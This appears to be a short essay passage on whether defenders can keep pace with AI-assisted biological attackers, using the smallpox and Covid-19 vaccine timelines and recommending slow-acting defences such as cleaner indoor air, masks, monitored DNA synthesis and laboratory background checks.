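Nobody can protect eight billion people from a disease within hours. Persson and Savulescu point out that the campaign to eradicate smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, even the worst governed, whereas colonists had spread the disease with infected blankets. Protecting people also took more knowledge than infecting them, because someone first had to discover a vaccine.

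A more intelligent designer could have saved only a few days in developing the Covid-19 vaccines, because most of the time went to trials and manufacturing. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Regulators authorised the first vaccines about eleven months later, after trials that could not finish until enough participants had fallen ill. Manufacturers then needed many more months to supply most of the world. An outbreak that starts with 10 cases and doubles every week passes a million in 17 weeks, well before a vaccine would be authorised on that timeline.

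The physical experiments that Luuk expects to slow an AI attacker would therefore slow defenders too, and could slow them more, since an attacker does not have to prove that anything is safe. Biological attacks are harder to start than attacks on computers, as the novices' struggles in the 2025 laboratory trial suggest. But if AI or automated laboratories remove that difficulty, defenders have no quick repair available.

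The most useful biological defences may be those that don't depend on a fast response. Cleaner indoor air and good masks work against many airborne diseases, including unidentified ones. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting people have their own machines to make it. He also suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories. These measures need money and political agreement more than new discoveries, so governments could begin them before anyone knows how much AI will help an attacker.
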